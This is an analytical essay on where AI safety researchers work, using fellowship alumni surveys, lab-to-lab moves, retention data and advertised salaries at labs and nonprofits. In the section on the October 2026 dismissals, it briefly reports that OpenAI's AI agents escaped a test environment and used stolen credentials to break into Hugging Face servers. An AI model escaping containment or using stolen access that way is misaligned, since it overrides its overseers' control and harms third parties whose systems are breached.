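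Testing the screening would take more effort, but an employer could do it without waiting for a survey. METR says it evaluates candidates mainly through work tests. An employer with such a test could give it to a random sample of the experienced applicants it would otherwise reject based on their written applications. If they did about as well as the people it normally lets through, its screening would be causing at least part of its shortage.

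## Where graduates of training programmes go

Unlike a nonprofit's application figures, a fellowship's alumni records can cover people wherever they end up, including at the labs. Several sets of career records exist, and most show about four in five graduates staying in AI safety. But they mostly count jobs on lab safety teams and jobs at nonprofits together, so they usually don't show what share of graduates went to the labs, which is the figure needed to test the claim.

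### Nine fellowships and 647 people

The broadest dataset covers 647 current fellows and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI and the Cambridge programme ERA. Its compiler reviewed their profiles using AI tools and personal judgement, and found that roughly 80% were working in AI safety.

One reader thought the biggest unanswered question was how many of these people worked at frontier labs, in which roles and at which companies. The compiler estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, but excluded anyone explicitly on a lab's safety team. Those people are counted in the 80%, along with staff at nonprofits, universities and public institutes, so the 4.5% figure doesn't show that few graduates join lab safety teams.

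The exclusion makes sense if the worry is that fellowships supply labs with people who make models more powerful. But it means the estimate can't show whether lab safety teams are the main destination, because it leaves out the people on those teams. About 518 of the 647 graduates were working in safety. The estimate would be 4.5% whether 100 of them were on lab safety teams (19% of the graduates in safety) or 300 were (58%).

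The 80% figure is also rough. Its compiler produced it quickly over one summer, had no formal definition of working in AI safety, and describes the results as directional. MATS gives a similar figure for its own alumni, which is mildly reassuring, but MATS fellows make up about a third of the dataset, so the two figures partly cover the same people.

Even a full breakdown of the alumni by employer would include up to 192 graduates of GovAI, Talos and IAPS, which mainly train people for governance and policy. Few of these graduates would be candidates for a machine-learning job at a lab or a nonprofit, so a comparison of where engineers go should leave them out.

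Another complication is that 72 of the 647 fellows (11.1%) went on to another fellowship. The proportion was 20.2% at ERA and only 6.9% at MATS, which suggests that ERA takes people at an earlier stage. Anyone measuring where graduates go should therefore wait for their first real job. They should also avoid adding up the successes that each programme reports, because a graduate of both ERA and GovAI who now works at Anthropic could be counted twice.

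### MATS's survey of its early alumni

MATS has followed its own graduates for longer. In 2024, it heard from 72 people, or 46% of those who had completed its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of these, 78% were doing some kind of alignment work, with 49% in a job or internship in alignment or control (limiting the harm a misaligned model could do) and 29% doing alignment research independently. One person, or 1.4%, was working on capabilities.

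A reader asked whether the 49% included safety jobs at labs. MATS replied that the figure generally did, and that it was researching where each alumnus had ended up and would share the results separately.

Even without those results, the survey suggests that most of the early graduates who replied weren't on lab safety teams. About 56 respondents were working on alignment, 35 in a job or internship and 21 independently. Labs would have needed 29 of the 35 to have more than half of the 56. That seems unlikely, because the sample job descriptions in the survey report include someone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and a co-founder of a safety company.

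If the 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, about 85 others didn't reply. The true share in alignment work could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of those 85 do it, to 90%, if all of them do. The real figure is presumably far from both extremes, but people who have left a field have less reason to fill in a survey about it.

The label "capabilities" is also ambiguous. MATS lists three alumni who chose it, two of whom answered too late to be included in the percentages. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the first and largest stage of training a model. Another described the job as "alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and the third was working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety. A graduate at a lab could therefore appear under safety, capabilities or both, depending on which boxes they ticked.

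### Fellows who wanted lab jobs and didn't get them

A smaller follow-up is more useful because it compares the jobs fellows wanted with the jobs they got. In 2024, 36 MATS fellows stayed on for a four-month extension to finish their research, and MATS heard from 18 of them about five months after the extension ended. Most of the group had aimed for a frontier lab and several had tried to join one, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do so and succeeded. One person joined a lab in a technical job outside safety.

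These fellows wanted to work at labs, but most ended up elsewhere. Of the 18, a third were doing independent research, 22% were doing PhDs and 17% had no job.

One likely reason is experience. Most fellows who answered an earlier survey, towards the end of the extension, were worried about their technical readiness, including whether they had the three to five years of software or machine-learning engineering that top labs asked for. If labs enforced that requirement, they were hiring people who had built careers elsewhere and had less need of a fellowship. In that case, the labs could be a very good destination for experienced engineers even though they were a poor one for fellows.

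The evidence is thin because the sample is only eighteen people and five months is a short time to get a job at a company with a long hiring process. Sara Price, one of the extension fellows whom MATS quotes, now leads Anthropic's Alignment Training team, according to the company's Anthropic Residency announcement, so any later count of the same 36 people would include at least one lab hire.

The success rate in the follow-up also depends on the definition of "working in safety". Of the 18 people, 61% were doing it full-time and another 22% were doing some safety-related work, so either 61% or 83% would be a defensible figure.

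### Newer figures from MATS

More recent figures cover many more people but give less detail about employers. In the call for applications to its ninth programme, MATS reports that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work in AI safety or security. More than 200 of them work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, the think tank RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and other organisations it does not name.

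MATS's call for applications comes closest to showing how its graduates divide between labs, nonprofits and government, but unfortunately it combines them. The three labs might employ 150 of the 200 or only 50. MATS has a list of more than 200 people and their employers, so it could quickly produce the split.

The call for the summer 2026 programme doesn't include even that total. MATS counts 446 fellows over four years, and says about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. If the 10% applies to all 446, about 45 people have co-founded a start-up. A founder who hires five people adds more to the number working outside the labs than one graduate who joins a lab takes away.

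Kidd gave similar numbers in January 2026 on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Kidd first described the 80% as having permanent jobs in AI safety, then added that some were independent researchers living on grants. About 98% of the 446 were employed in some capacity. That leaves about 2% without work, compared with 17% in the 2024 follow-up, perhaps because many of the 446 had had years to find work.

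Kidd gave no breakdown by employer either, but did say that Anthropic's Alignment Science team was tripling every year and FAR AI, a nonprofit, was doubling. At those rates, a lab team and a nonprofit that each started with 30 people would have 270 and 120 after two years. Such growth probably won't last long, but it is a good reason not to assume that graduates in 2026 face the same market as the fellows who couldn't get into a lab in 2024.

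#### Safety jobs and capabilities jobs

In the 2024 survey, the ratio of safety to capabilities jobs was 35:1 among people with jobs or internships. A later online discussion put the ratio in MATS's career records at 8:1. Either more graduates have since gone into capabilities, or the survey missed some who already had, which is quite plausible given how few alumni replied.

If 80% of alumni work in safety and the ratio of safety to capabilities work is 8:1, then about 10% work in capabilities. That is more than twice the 4.5% of people in the wider dataset who work at frontier labs outside safety teams. The two figures needn't conflict, because people also do capabilities work at smaller AI companies, and the dataset includes many policy fellows who would never do such work.

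People mostly use the ratio to argue about whether training programmes do more good than harm. A ratio of 8:1 would worry a pessimist who thinks one extra capabilities researcher cancels out many safety researchers. But it is very weak evidence of where safety researchers work, because an alignment researcher at Anthropic and one at Redwood Research both count towards the eight.

### The labs' own programmes

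The best figure for how many trainees join a lab comes from one of the labs, Anthropic. Its Fellows Program pays people to work on safety research for four months with a mentor from the company. Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full-time to work on AI safety.

The 35% covers only past cohorts, whose size Anthropic doesn't give. If all 200 or more fellows had finished, at least 70 joined Anthropic. If 50 were still in their placements, about 53 did. Either way, Anthropic has probably hired more people from its own fellowship in under two years than METR employed in the summer of 2026.

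The numbers must have risen quickly, because Anthropic launched the programme as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. At a similar hiring rate, the first cohort would have produced about five recruits. The 2025 field count recorded only 40 safety staff at Anthropic. Fifty hires through this programme would more than double that, which is another reason to think the count is now far too low.

According to a copy of an Anthropic job advertisement, 25–50% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer. If that range and the 35% describe the same cohorts, at least 70% of the fellows with offers accepted them, since 35 is 70% of 50.

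This is rare evidence on whether practitioners prefer the labs, and it suggests that they do. But it is biased towards the labs, because people who chose to spend four months at Anthropic presumably liked the idea of working there, and many may have had no competing offer from a nonprofit.

If 35% of fellows joined Anthropic, up to 65% did not, and Anthropic says it has supported many more fellows to work on safety at other organisations. Some of those may be other labs, but if most are nonprofits, institutes and universities, even a frontier lab's own fellowship sends more people to organisations outside the frontier labs than to the lab that runs it.

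MATS can also lead to jobs at the labs. Its mentors include staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who see a fellow work for three months. They often see more, since Kidd says about 75% of fellows continue into an extension. cleverhack says MATS frequently leads to lab roles but gives no number.

#### A route for senior people

Unlike these fellowships, the Anthropic Residency is mainly for people with long careers. Anthropic wants professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and staff-level engineers (a senior grade at technology companies) who want to move into full-time work on making AI safe and beneficial. Pay is equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year, and each resident gets a mentor at the company, computing power for experiments and time set aside for study.

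Applicants don't need a background in machine learning. Anthropic argues that AI research increasingly depends on framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing, and that senior people in other quantitative fields often already do both well. These are much the same abilities that hiring managers told MATS Research they couldn't find.

Career changers complicate the count of experienced practitioners. A physicist who joins Anthropic through the Residency after running a laboratory for 20 years is a very experienced researcher, but doesn't have five years of professional machine-learning experience. Applying the five-year threshold strictly would exclude this physicist, while relaxing it would add someone nonprofits may not have been counting among the practitioners they lacked.

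Paying senior salaries to people still learning the field is also consistent with the hiring managers' reports of a shortage at the labs, though Anthropic may simply want the best researchers from every subject.

Applications for the current round closed on 22 November 2026, so it is too early to know how many residents will stay at Anthropic. Anthropic says it wants every resident to be able to continue in AI research full-time, "whether at Anthropic or elsewhere". Publishing the number who choose to go elsewhere would be useful.

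The MATS Residency competes for similar people. One of its three tracks, Bridge, is for experienced academics and industry professionals from neighbouring fields, including machine-learning professors and senior industry researchers. It is also open to MATS alumni who are temporarily unable to join a frontier lab. MATS evidently expects some residents to join a lab later, and a count taken during the residency would wrongly record them as working outside the labs.

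### How many fellows are experienced

No programme publishes its graduates' destinations by years of experience, so the only evidence of their seniority is general data on fellows. In the 2024 survey, 40% of the MATS alumni who replied had a bachelor's as their highest degree, 40% had a master's and 20% had a PhD. In January 2026, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the median fellow was 27, that about 15% had a PhD and that 20% had no bachelor's degree. The oldest was between 55 and 60.

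Someone who starts a machine-learning job straight out of university at 22 has only just reached five years' experience at 27. Half of MATS fellows are that age or younger, and many of the older ones spent some of the years after their first degree on a master's or a PhD. Fellows with at least five years' experience are therefore probably well under half of the total, and could easily be a fifth or less.

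Because the sample includes so few experienced people, an average for all fellows could hide a completely different pattern among the experienced ones. In a hypothetical group of 100 graduates, 20 of the 85 juniors and 10 of the 15 experienced people go to labs. Labs then take 30% of the whole group but 67% of the experienced people. A nonprofit that saw only the 30% would miss that labs were its main competitor for experienced staff, the people it most wanted to hire.

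Experienced practitioners who do a fellowship may also differ from those who don't. They have given up a salary for a few months to retrain, which someone with a lab offer has no need to do. One alumnus in the 2024 survey had left a job as a machine-learning engineer and thought that staying would probably have improved their engineering skills more. Engineers who think the same may apply directly to a lab, or transfer within one, and never appear in a fellowship's records.

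The career data give a reasonable picture of newcomers, many of whom want lab jobs, though a good share end up elsewhere. The data don't show where experienced practitioners go. Labs might or might not be the main destination for experienced people, whether they hired only a quarter of all fellows or most of them.

A researcher could get much closer to an answer with existing data. The compiler of the 647 profiles shares the raw dataset on request. The researcher could add each person's current employer, whether they are on a safety team, and how many years they had worked in machine learning before the fellowship. At ten minutes a profile, this would take about 108 hours, or less than three weeks of full-time work.

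## Senior researchers who joined or left lab safety teams

Fellowship records mainly cover newcomers, so the best public evidence about senior people is their individual moves. Journalists report the moves of well-known researchers, and biographies sometimes record those of others. Of 15 people documented as leaving a frontier lab's safety or policy staff for a known destination, six went straight to another frontier lab. If that is typical, experienced safety researchers stay at frontier labs overall for much longer than they stay at any one lab.

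### Moves between labs

The best-known case is Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI created the team in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people. Leike resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic. *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), a Chinese-language survey of the labs' safety teams, reports that Leike's Alignment Science team at Anthropic took up much the same problems as Superalignment.

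Andrea Vallone also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic's alignment team in January 2026 and now reports to Leike. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*, Vallone spent three years at OpenAI, founded the Model Policy research team there, and led work on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence.

Anthropic has also hired from Google DeepMind. Nicholas Carlini, an expert in adversarial machine learning (the study of how attackers can make models fail), moved in March 2025. In *Career Update*, Willison attributes the move partly to frustration with publishing at DeepMind. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher, followed in June 2026.

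At least one person, Dylan Scandinaro, has gone the other way. He left a safety job at Anthropic to become OpenAI's Head of Preparedness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

These moves didn't change the total number of safety staff at the labs or take anyone from a nonprofit. The moves are mild evidence that senior researchers prefer labs, because they could presumably have found work at a nonprofit or a university but chose a second lab. However, the reports don't mention any outside offers, so there may have been none.

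Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 to do capabilities work, using Claude to speed up the pretraining team's research. 苗 lists his move alongside the changes in the labs' safety teams, so it could be mistaken for a safety hire.

### From outside organisations into labs

Moves from outside organisations are more directly relevant to the nonprofits' shortage, because the lab hired someone who was already doing safety work. The Org's *Mikita Balesni* lists Balesni as a research scientist at Apollo Research in London, studying strategic deception in frontier models. Balesni later joined OpenAI. Apollo also seems to have lost Chughtai to Google DeepMind in 2025, and losing even two researchers is serious for a small group.

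Tomek Korbak has moved in and out of the labs. MATS's *Tomek Korbak* lists a doctorate from the University of Sussex and a stint as a visiting researcher at New York University. Korbak then trained models to be honest at Anthropic, worked at the UK's AI Security Institute on AI control and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), and joined OpenAI to monitor AI agents for misalignment. FAR AI's profile, *Tomek Korbak*, adds earlier work at that nonprofit on aligning language models with human preferences. Whether a count of lab safety staff included Korbak would therefore depend on the year.

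Labs also hire from universities. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team, did a doctorate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the valuable work people do.) If Shah joined DeepMind soon after the doctorate, Shah counts as a newcomer at that point under the five-year rule, despite now being one of the most senior people in the field. Some of the labs' other experienced staff may also have gained most of their experience at the labs. Any who did were still inexperienced when they chose where to work, so the labs did not take them from nonprofits as experienced practitioners.

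Experienced engineers from outside safety are harder to find in press coverage, but one of MATS's mentors is an example. He is a research scientist working on interpretability at OpenAI, and from 2015 to 2022 he was a core developer of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. BlueDot's hiring managers said they would accept this kind of record in place of safety experience.

Balesni and Korbak are the most relevant cases for judging whether the labs caused the shortage, because both had worked outside the labs before OpenAI hired them. Labs therefore do hire at least some people whom outside organisations could employ, but a handful of cases can't show whether they hired ten such people or 200. The biographies also don't date each job, so it is unclear whether either researcher had five years of professional experience when OpenAI hired them.

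### OpenAI's losses since 2024

The largest reported loss of safety staff at a lab happened at OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left the company that April, estimated in August that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Those who left included co-founder John Schulman. Kokotajlo thought people were giving up individually, not as part of a coordinated protest.

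This is one critic's estimate, made four months after he left, though Goldman quotes no rival figure from OpenAI. It counts the original members who remained and excludes new hires. The 2025 field count gives 15 for OpenAI, very close to the 16 here, so it may describe the team near its smallest.

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, when Leike and Sutskever left. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of the remaining members had moved to other teams, where they could work on similar projects. In September 2024, OpenAI set up another group, Mission Alignment, under Joshua Achiam. According to 苗, the company ended it in February 2026 and reassigned its six members to research and product teams. Those who moved to product teams may well have stopped doing safety work.

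Achiam left in July 2026 after nine years, at about the same time as Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. 苗 counts Heidecke as the sixth senior safety leader to leave OpenAI in two years and gives destinations for four of the earlier ones. Leike and Vallone went to Anthropic, while Miles Brundage and Steven Adler left to work with nonprofits. Fortune (2024) reports that Brundage planned to found or join one that works on AI policy. Both came from policy work, so they did not fill the machine-learning engineering roles that nonprofits say they struggle to fill.

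#### The October 2026 dismissals

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) describes OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed them over the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The researchers published a letter on 8 October denying that they had mishandled sensitive information, and OpenAI defended its decision the next day.

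OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

Korbak says OpenAI told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also warns that the company's communications about the firings have discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

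Outsiders can't choose between these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. In 2024, OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks: Leopold Aschenbrenner, of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent some time on safety (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*).

Korbak, Balesni and Wang didn't choose to leave, so their departure isn't evidence that experienced people prefer to work elsewhere. It does make OpenAI a less secure place to work, especially for anyone whose job includes talking to outside evaluators. Even three people could also make a sizeable difference to an outside organisation. If they all joined METR, for example, they would add nearly a tenth to the 35 staff it had in the summer.

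#### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that his post announcing it had over 115 million views, and that he left two months before his shares would have vested. According to PBS, Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said both were more focused on beating their competitors than on safety.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) places Coxon on the pretraining team, not a safety team, so his resignation did not reduce the labs' safety staff. If he joins a nonprofit to work on safety, he will be new to the field.

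Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, a colleague of Coxon's who leads alignment science work at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and added that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger was still at the company at the time, so serious worry about what a lab is doing evidently doesn't always make a senior safety researcher leave, and it may be a reason to stay.

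### Where leavers go

A few others who left have known destinations. Sutskever started the AI company SSI. Lilian Weng, who led safety work at OpenAI, joined Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, left in February 2026 to study poetry. Cullen O'Keefe went from OpenAI to the Institute for Law & AI. At METR, Barnes came from OpenAI and Benton from Anthropic.

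| First destination after leaving a lab | People |
|---|---|
| Another frontier lab | Leike, Schulman, Vallone, Carlini, Conmy, Scandinaro |
| A new AI company | Sutskever, Weng |
| Technical work at a nonprofit or public institute | Barnes, Benton, Korbak |
| Policy or legal work at a nonprofit | Brundage, Adler, O'Keefe |
| Out of AI safety | Sharma |

Excluding the three policy and legal people, six of the remaining 12 went to another frontier lab and three to an outside organisation. Two of the six are debatable. Carlini worked on attacks and security at DeepMind, and Vallone worked on how models should behave with vulnerable users, which is very different from what most safety nonprofits do. If both are excluded, four of the remaining ten went to another lab, which is still the most common destination.

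Some of these researchers moved again after their first destination. Schulman spent about six months at Anthropic before moving to Thinking Machines. Korbak went back to a lab after the AI Security Institute, and OpenAI has now dismissed him. Counting only where people ended up would move Schulman out of the top row and leave only Barnes and Benton in technical work at an outside organisation.

Most of these people stayed in lab work longer than they stayed at any one lab. A nonprofit that hopes to hire dissatisfied researchers when they leave OpenAI will therefore have to compete with Anthropic for them. But some lab researchers, such as Barnes and Benton, do move to outside organisations, which would struggle to train such people themselves.

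### Retention across whole companies

We can't tell from the individual cases how many people stay. The most widely quoted retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public LinkedIn profiles. It calculated the share of each company's employees still there at the end of their second year.

| Company | Still there after two years | Time for half to leave at the same rate |
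|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 6.2 years |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 5.6 years |
| OpenAI | 67% | 3.5 years |
| Meta | 64% | 3.1 years |

The last column is a simple extrapolation, and real departures are less regular. For example, many people probably wait until their shares vest, which Coxon deliberately didn't do.

These percentages cover all staff, including sales and recruiting, so a lab's safety team could have much higher or lower turnover. At OpenAI in 2024, the safety team's turnover seems to have been much higher. If members of the AGI safety group had left at the company-wide rate, about four of the 30 would have gone in the first eight months of the year, but Kokotajlo estimates that 14 did. The comparison is rough because SignalFire measures people's first two years at a company and some of the 30 had been there longer, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

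A single company's retention rate also understates how many people stay at frontier labs. After two years, 67% of OpenAI's recruits are still at the company. If half of those who leave go to another frontier lab, as in the 12 technical cases, about 84% would still be at a frontier lab.

Newer data on researchers and engineers support the idea that many people who leave one lab join another. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki Data's analysis of 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. At most 40% went to all other employers, including nonprofits, universities, public institutes and start-ups. Zeki's figures are more relevant than SignalFire's because they exclude managers and sales staff, but they don't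 separate safety research from other research.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. Part of this may reflect company size. If, hypothetically, OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic and engineers at both were equally likely to switch, three would move to Anthropic for each one who moved to OpenAI. SignalFire notes that DeepMind's staff was larger and had served longer, which made departures more likely.

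Growth distorts the comparison in a similar way. Zeki reports that Anthropic gained 22 researchers and engineers in 2025 for each one it lost, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI. Part of that nearly fourfold difference comes from Anthropic's faster growth, which averaged 152% a year against OpenAI's 97%. A company that starts with 100 people would lose about seven in a year at Anthropic's growth rate and ratio, and about 21, or three times as many, at OpenAI's.

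Noncompete clauses may also raise the retention figures. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, mentions reports that DeepMind uses them to keep some researchers from joining a rival for six to 12 months, on full salary. Someone waiting out a noncompete may still list DeepMind as an employer on LinkedIn. The clauses reportedly apply to rival firms, so a nonprofit might be able to hire the same person sooner, which would be one of its few advantages over Anthropic.

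SignalFire's figures have other weaknesses. They rely on LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and don't always update. The firm invests in AI companies and presents the findings as evidence of its data platform's quality, which gives it a reason to publish striking numbers. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) warned that Anthropic's and OpenAI's short histories made their retention hard to judge. The figures describe 2023 and 2024, and SignalFire (2026) did not update them in its next annual report.

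SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) reports that 88% of people offered a technical job at Anthropic accept it. This mainly shows how the company does against other technology employers, since most people with an Anthropic offer have probably never applied to a nonprofit. Even if the other 12% all went to nonprofits, which is very unlikely, about seven people would be choosing Anthropic for each one who chose a nonprofit.

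### Moves that nobody reports

Journalists cover people who are already well known, and they cover departures more than arrivals. Suppose a lab safety team of 100 people hires 40 more in a year and loses 10. If newspapers report five of the departures and two of the arrivals, a reader will think the team is shrinking, even though it has grown to 130. The arrival of the OpenAI developer who used to work on scikit-learn got little coverage, and transfers within a company get even less.

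The press may also exaggerate how often people go from one lab to another. Journalists cover moves between famous rivals as business news, but a researcher's move from Anthropic to a government institute may appear only in their biography, as Korbak's did. If journalists missed six more moves like that one, outside organisations would have nine of 18 technical leavers and the labs six. The ranking in the table is therefore much less certain than Zeki's 60%, although Zeki's figure covers researchers of every kind.

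Researchers who stay get less notice than those who join or leave. Goldman's article mentions the 16 people who remained at OpenAI in August 2024 only as those left after the others had gone. Hubinger's position became news because of a reply to someone who was leaving. Olson counted about 373 safety staff at four labs, most of whom have presumably never been the subject of an article. They matter far more to the claim about experienced practitioners than the 15 people whose moves are on record.

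## Pay, computing power and access to models

Records show where senior researchers moved, but seldom which other offers they had. The choices of people with offers from both a lab and an outside organisation therefore have to be inferred from advertised pay and movers' own explanations. This evidence suggests that most people with both offers would probably take the lab's, but that salary matters less than those who complain about richer employers imply.

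### How economists model the choice

People compare more than salaries, so economists ask how much money a job's other conditions are worth to the person choosing. In this model, someone takes the lab job when

w_L + v_L > w_O + v_O

where w is a year's pay and v is the dollar value that the person puts on a year of the job's conditions, such as its colleagues, its tools and the freedom to publish. L stands for the lab and O for the outside organisation. The outside job wins if the extra value of its conditions, v_O − v_L, is larger than the pay gap, w_L − w_O. Someone who thinks it is wrong to work for a frontier lab has a very low v_L, possibly so low that no salary could make up for it.

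There is good evidence that people act on such values. *Wage Dispersion* uses a survey by Alan Krueger and Andreas Mueller of people drawing unemployment benefits in New Jersey in the autumn of 2009. The survey recorded the lowest pay each person said they would accept, the offers they then got and whether they took them. Many took jobs that paid less than that minimum, which suggests that something else about the job appealed to them. A smaller number turned down jobs that paid more.

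A typical person's v is harder to estimate because people have already sorted themselves into jobs. The economist A. D. Roy described the problem in 1951 with an imaginary village where everyone either hunts or fishes, whichever earns them more. The people who fish are not a random sample of villagers, so their catch is a poor guide to what the hunters would catch if they fished. METR's staff have likewise all accepted METR's terms, so asking them what independence is worth would give too high a figure for experienced practitioners in general. Asking Anthropic's staff would give too low a figure.

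Employers tend to offer more able scientists both higher pay and more freedom, which can hide any trade-off between the two. To get around part of this problem, Scott Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, collected data on biologists finishing postdoctoral posts who had several job offers, and compared the offers made to the same person.

In an invented example, an able scientist has two offers of $140,000 with freedom to do research and one of $160,000 without it. A less able scientist has one offer of $90,000 with freedom and two of $110,000 without. Each would give up $20,000 by choosing freedom, but the jobs with freedom pay about $123,300 on average and the others about $126,700, so the cost of freedom looks like about $3,000.

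Stern found that offers with more scientific freedom paid less, even when he left out academic jobs. The result depended on comparing offers made to the same person. It shows how much less employers pay when they offer more freedom, but scientists facing the same pay difference can value freedom very differently. *The Price of Silence*, a later survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, asked how much extra pay they would need to take an industry research job that restricted publishing. The answers varied widely, and some would have given up publishing for no extra pay. More able and better-trained scientists wanted more, as did those who cared about advancing knowledge, compared with those who mainly wanted publications to help them get jobs.

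Both studies are about early-career biologists. An engineer with ten years in industry, who may never have published a paper, could easily value publishing less.

### What the jobs pay

Several employers advertise safety jobs that an experienced engineer could compare. Anthropic wants significant software, machine-learning or research engineering experience for its Alignment Science job. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* job involves training AI agents to avoid harmful actions, and applicants don't need to have worked on safety before. For its *Researcher, Alignment Science* job, OpenAI asks for strong hands-on experience with large models. Google DeepMind requires six years' experience for its *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026) job and three years, which is below the five-year line, for its *Research Engineer, AGI Safety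 and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) job.

Outside the labs, METR (2026) is looking for experienced researchers who can also lead large software projects, mainly to run its tests of new models. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems, has a *Research Scientist/Research Engineer* job, and FAR AI, another nonprofit, has a *Senior Research Engineer* job. UK AISI's *Misuse Red Team* is for people from junior to principal level who can attack the safeguards on frontier models and study how well they hold up.

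| Employer | Job | Advertised salary | On top of salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment Science | $350,000–$500,000 | Equity |
| OpenAI | Agent Safety | $380,000–$500,000 | Equity |
| OpenAI | Alignment Science | $250,000–$445,000 | Equity |
| Google DeepMind | Senior staff scientist, Gemini Safety | $262,000–$365,000 | 25% bonus target, equity |
| Google DeepMind | Research engineer, AGI Safety | $174,000–$253,000 | 15% bonus target, equity |
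| METR | Member of Technical Staff | $285,548–$503,116 | Benefits, no equity |
| Transluce | Research scientist or engineer | $250,000–$500,000 | Benefits, no equity |
| FAR AI | Senior research engineer | $150,000–$250,000 | Benefits, no equity |
| UK AISI | Misuse Red Team | £65,000–£145,000 | Pension, no equity |

METR's salaries are close to the labs'. The middle of its range is about $394,000, which is 7% below the middle of Anthropic's and slightly above the $392,000 that a senior staff scientist at DeepMind would get from a mid-range salary and a full target bonus. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with top AI labs, which seems fair, and the nonprofit will consider paying exceptional people with long experience much more than the stated range. Transluce's range is similar to METR's.

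The top of FAR AI's advertised range, by contrast, is $100,000 below the bottom of Anthropic's. Some nonprofits can therefore match lab salaries, but not all. Advertised ranges also don't show where in the range an employer usually hires. If Anthropic pays experienced people near the top and METR pays them near the middle, the real gap is more than $100,000.

The public institute is furthest behind on pay. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) offers £250,000–£270,000, while the AI Security Institute normally pays at most £145,000 in London. The institute also makes a 28.97% pension contribution, but only on the base salary of £74,605, because the rest is a technical allowance. That adds about £21,600, for a total of about £166,600. Someone who chose this over the bottom of Anthropic's range would give up about £83,000 a year, before counting any equity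 or pension from Anthropic.

The gap is larger for many jobs at the institute. UK AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, for the team that studies whether tests of AI models can still be trusted, lists expected pay of £85,000–£95,000, or perhaps £105,000–£115,000 for an exceptional candidate. UK AISI's *Research Director* lists £105,000–£145,000 as the usual pay for senior technical staff, but the institute will consider more for the director, who would typically have at least five years of machine-learning research experience.

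METR's history is a rough test of whether higher salaries fix a talent shortage. In 2024, it advertised $180,000–$420,000 for research engineers. By March 2026, the bottom of its range for technical staff was 59% higher and the top 20% higher, yet Barnes still called talent the main bottleneck that summer. Labs may have raised their pay just as fast, and the 2026 job isn't identical to the 2024 one. But if salary were the whole problem, an increase of this size should have made hiring noticeably easier.

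### What equity does to the comparison

Equity is the part of lab pay that nonprofits can't match, because they have no shares to give. In an older recruitment post, METR described its pay as competitive with technology jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area, "excluding equity". Equity could be worth more than the rest of a lab's pay package. The lab advertisements don't give the size of equity grants, so the largest difference in pay between a lab and METR may not be public.

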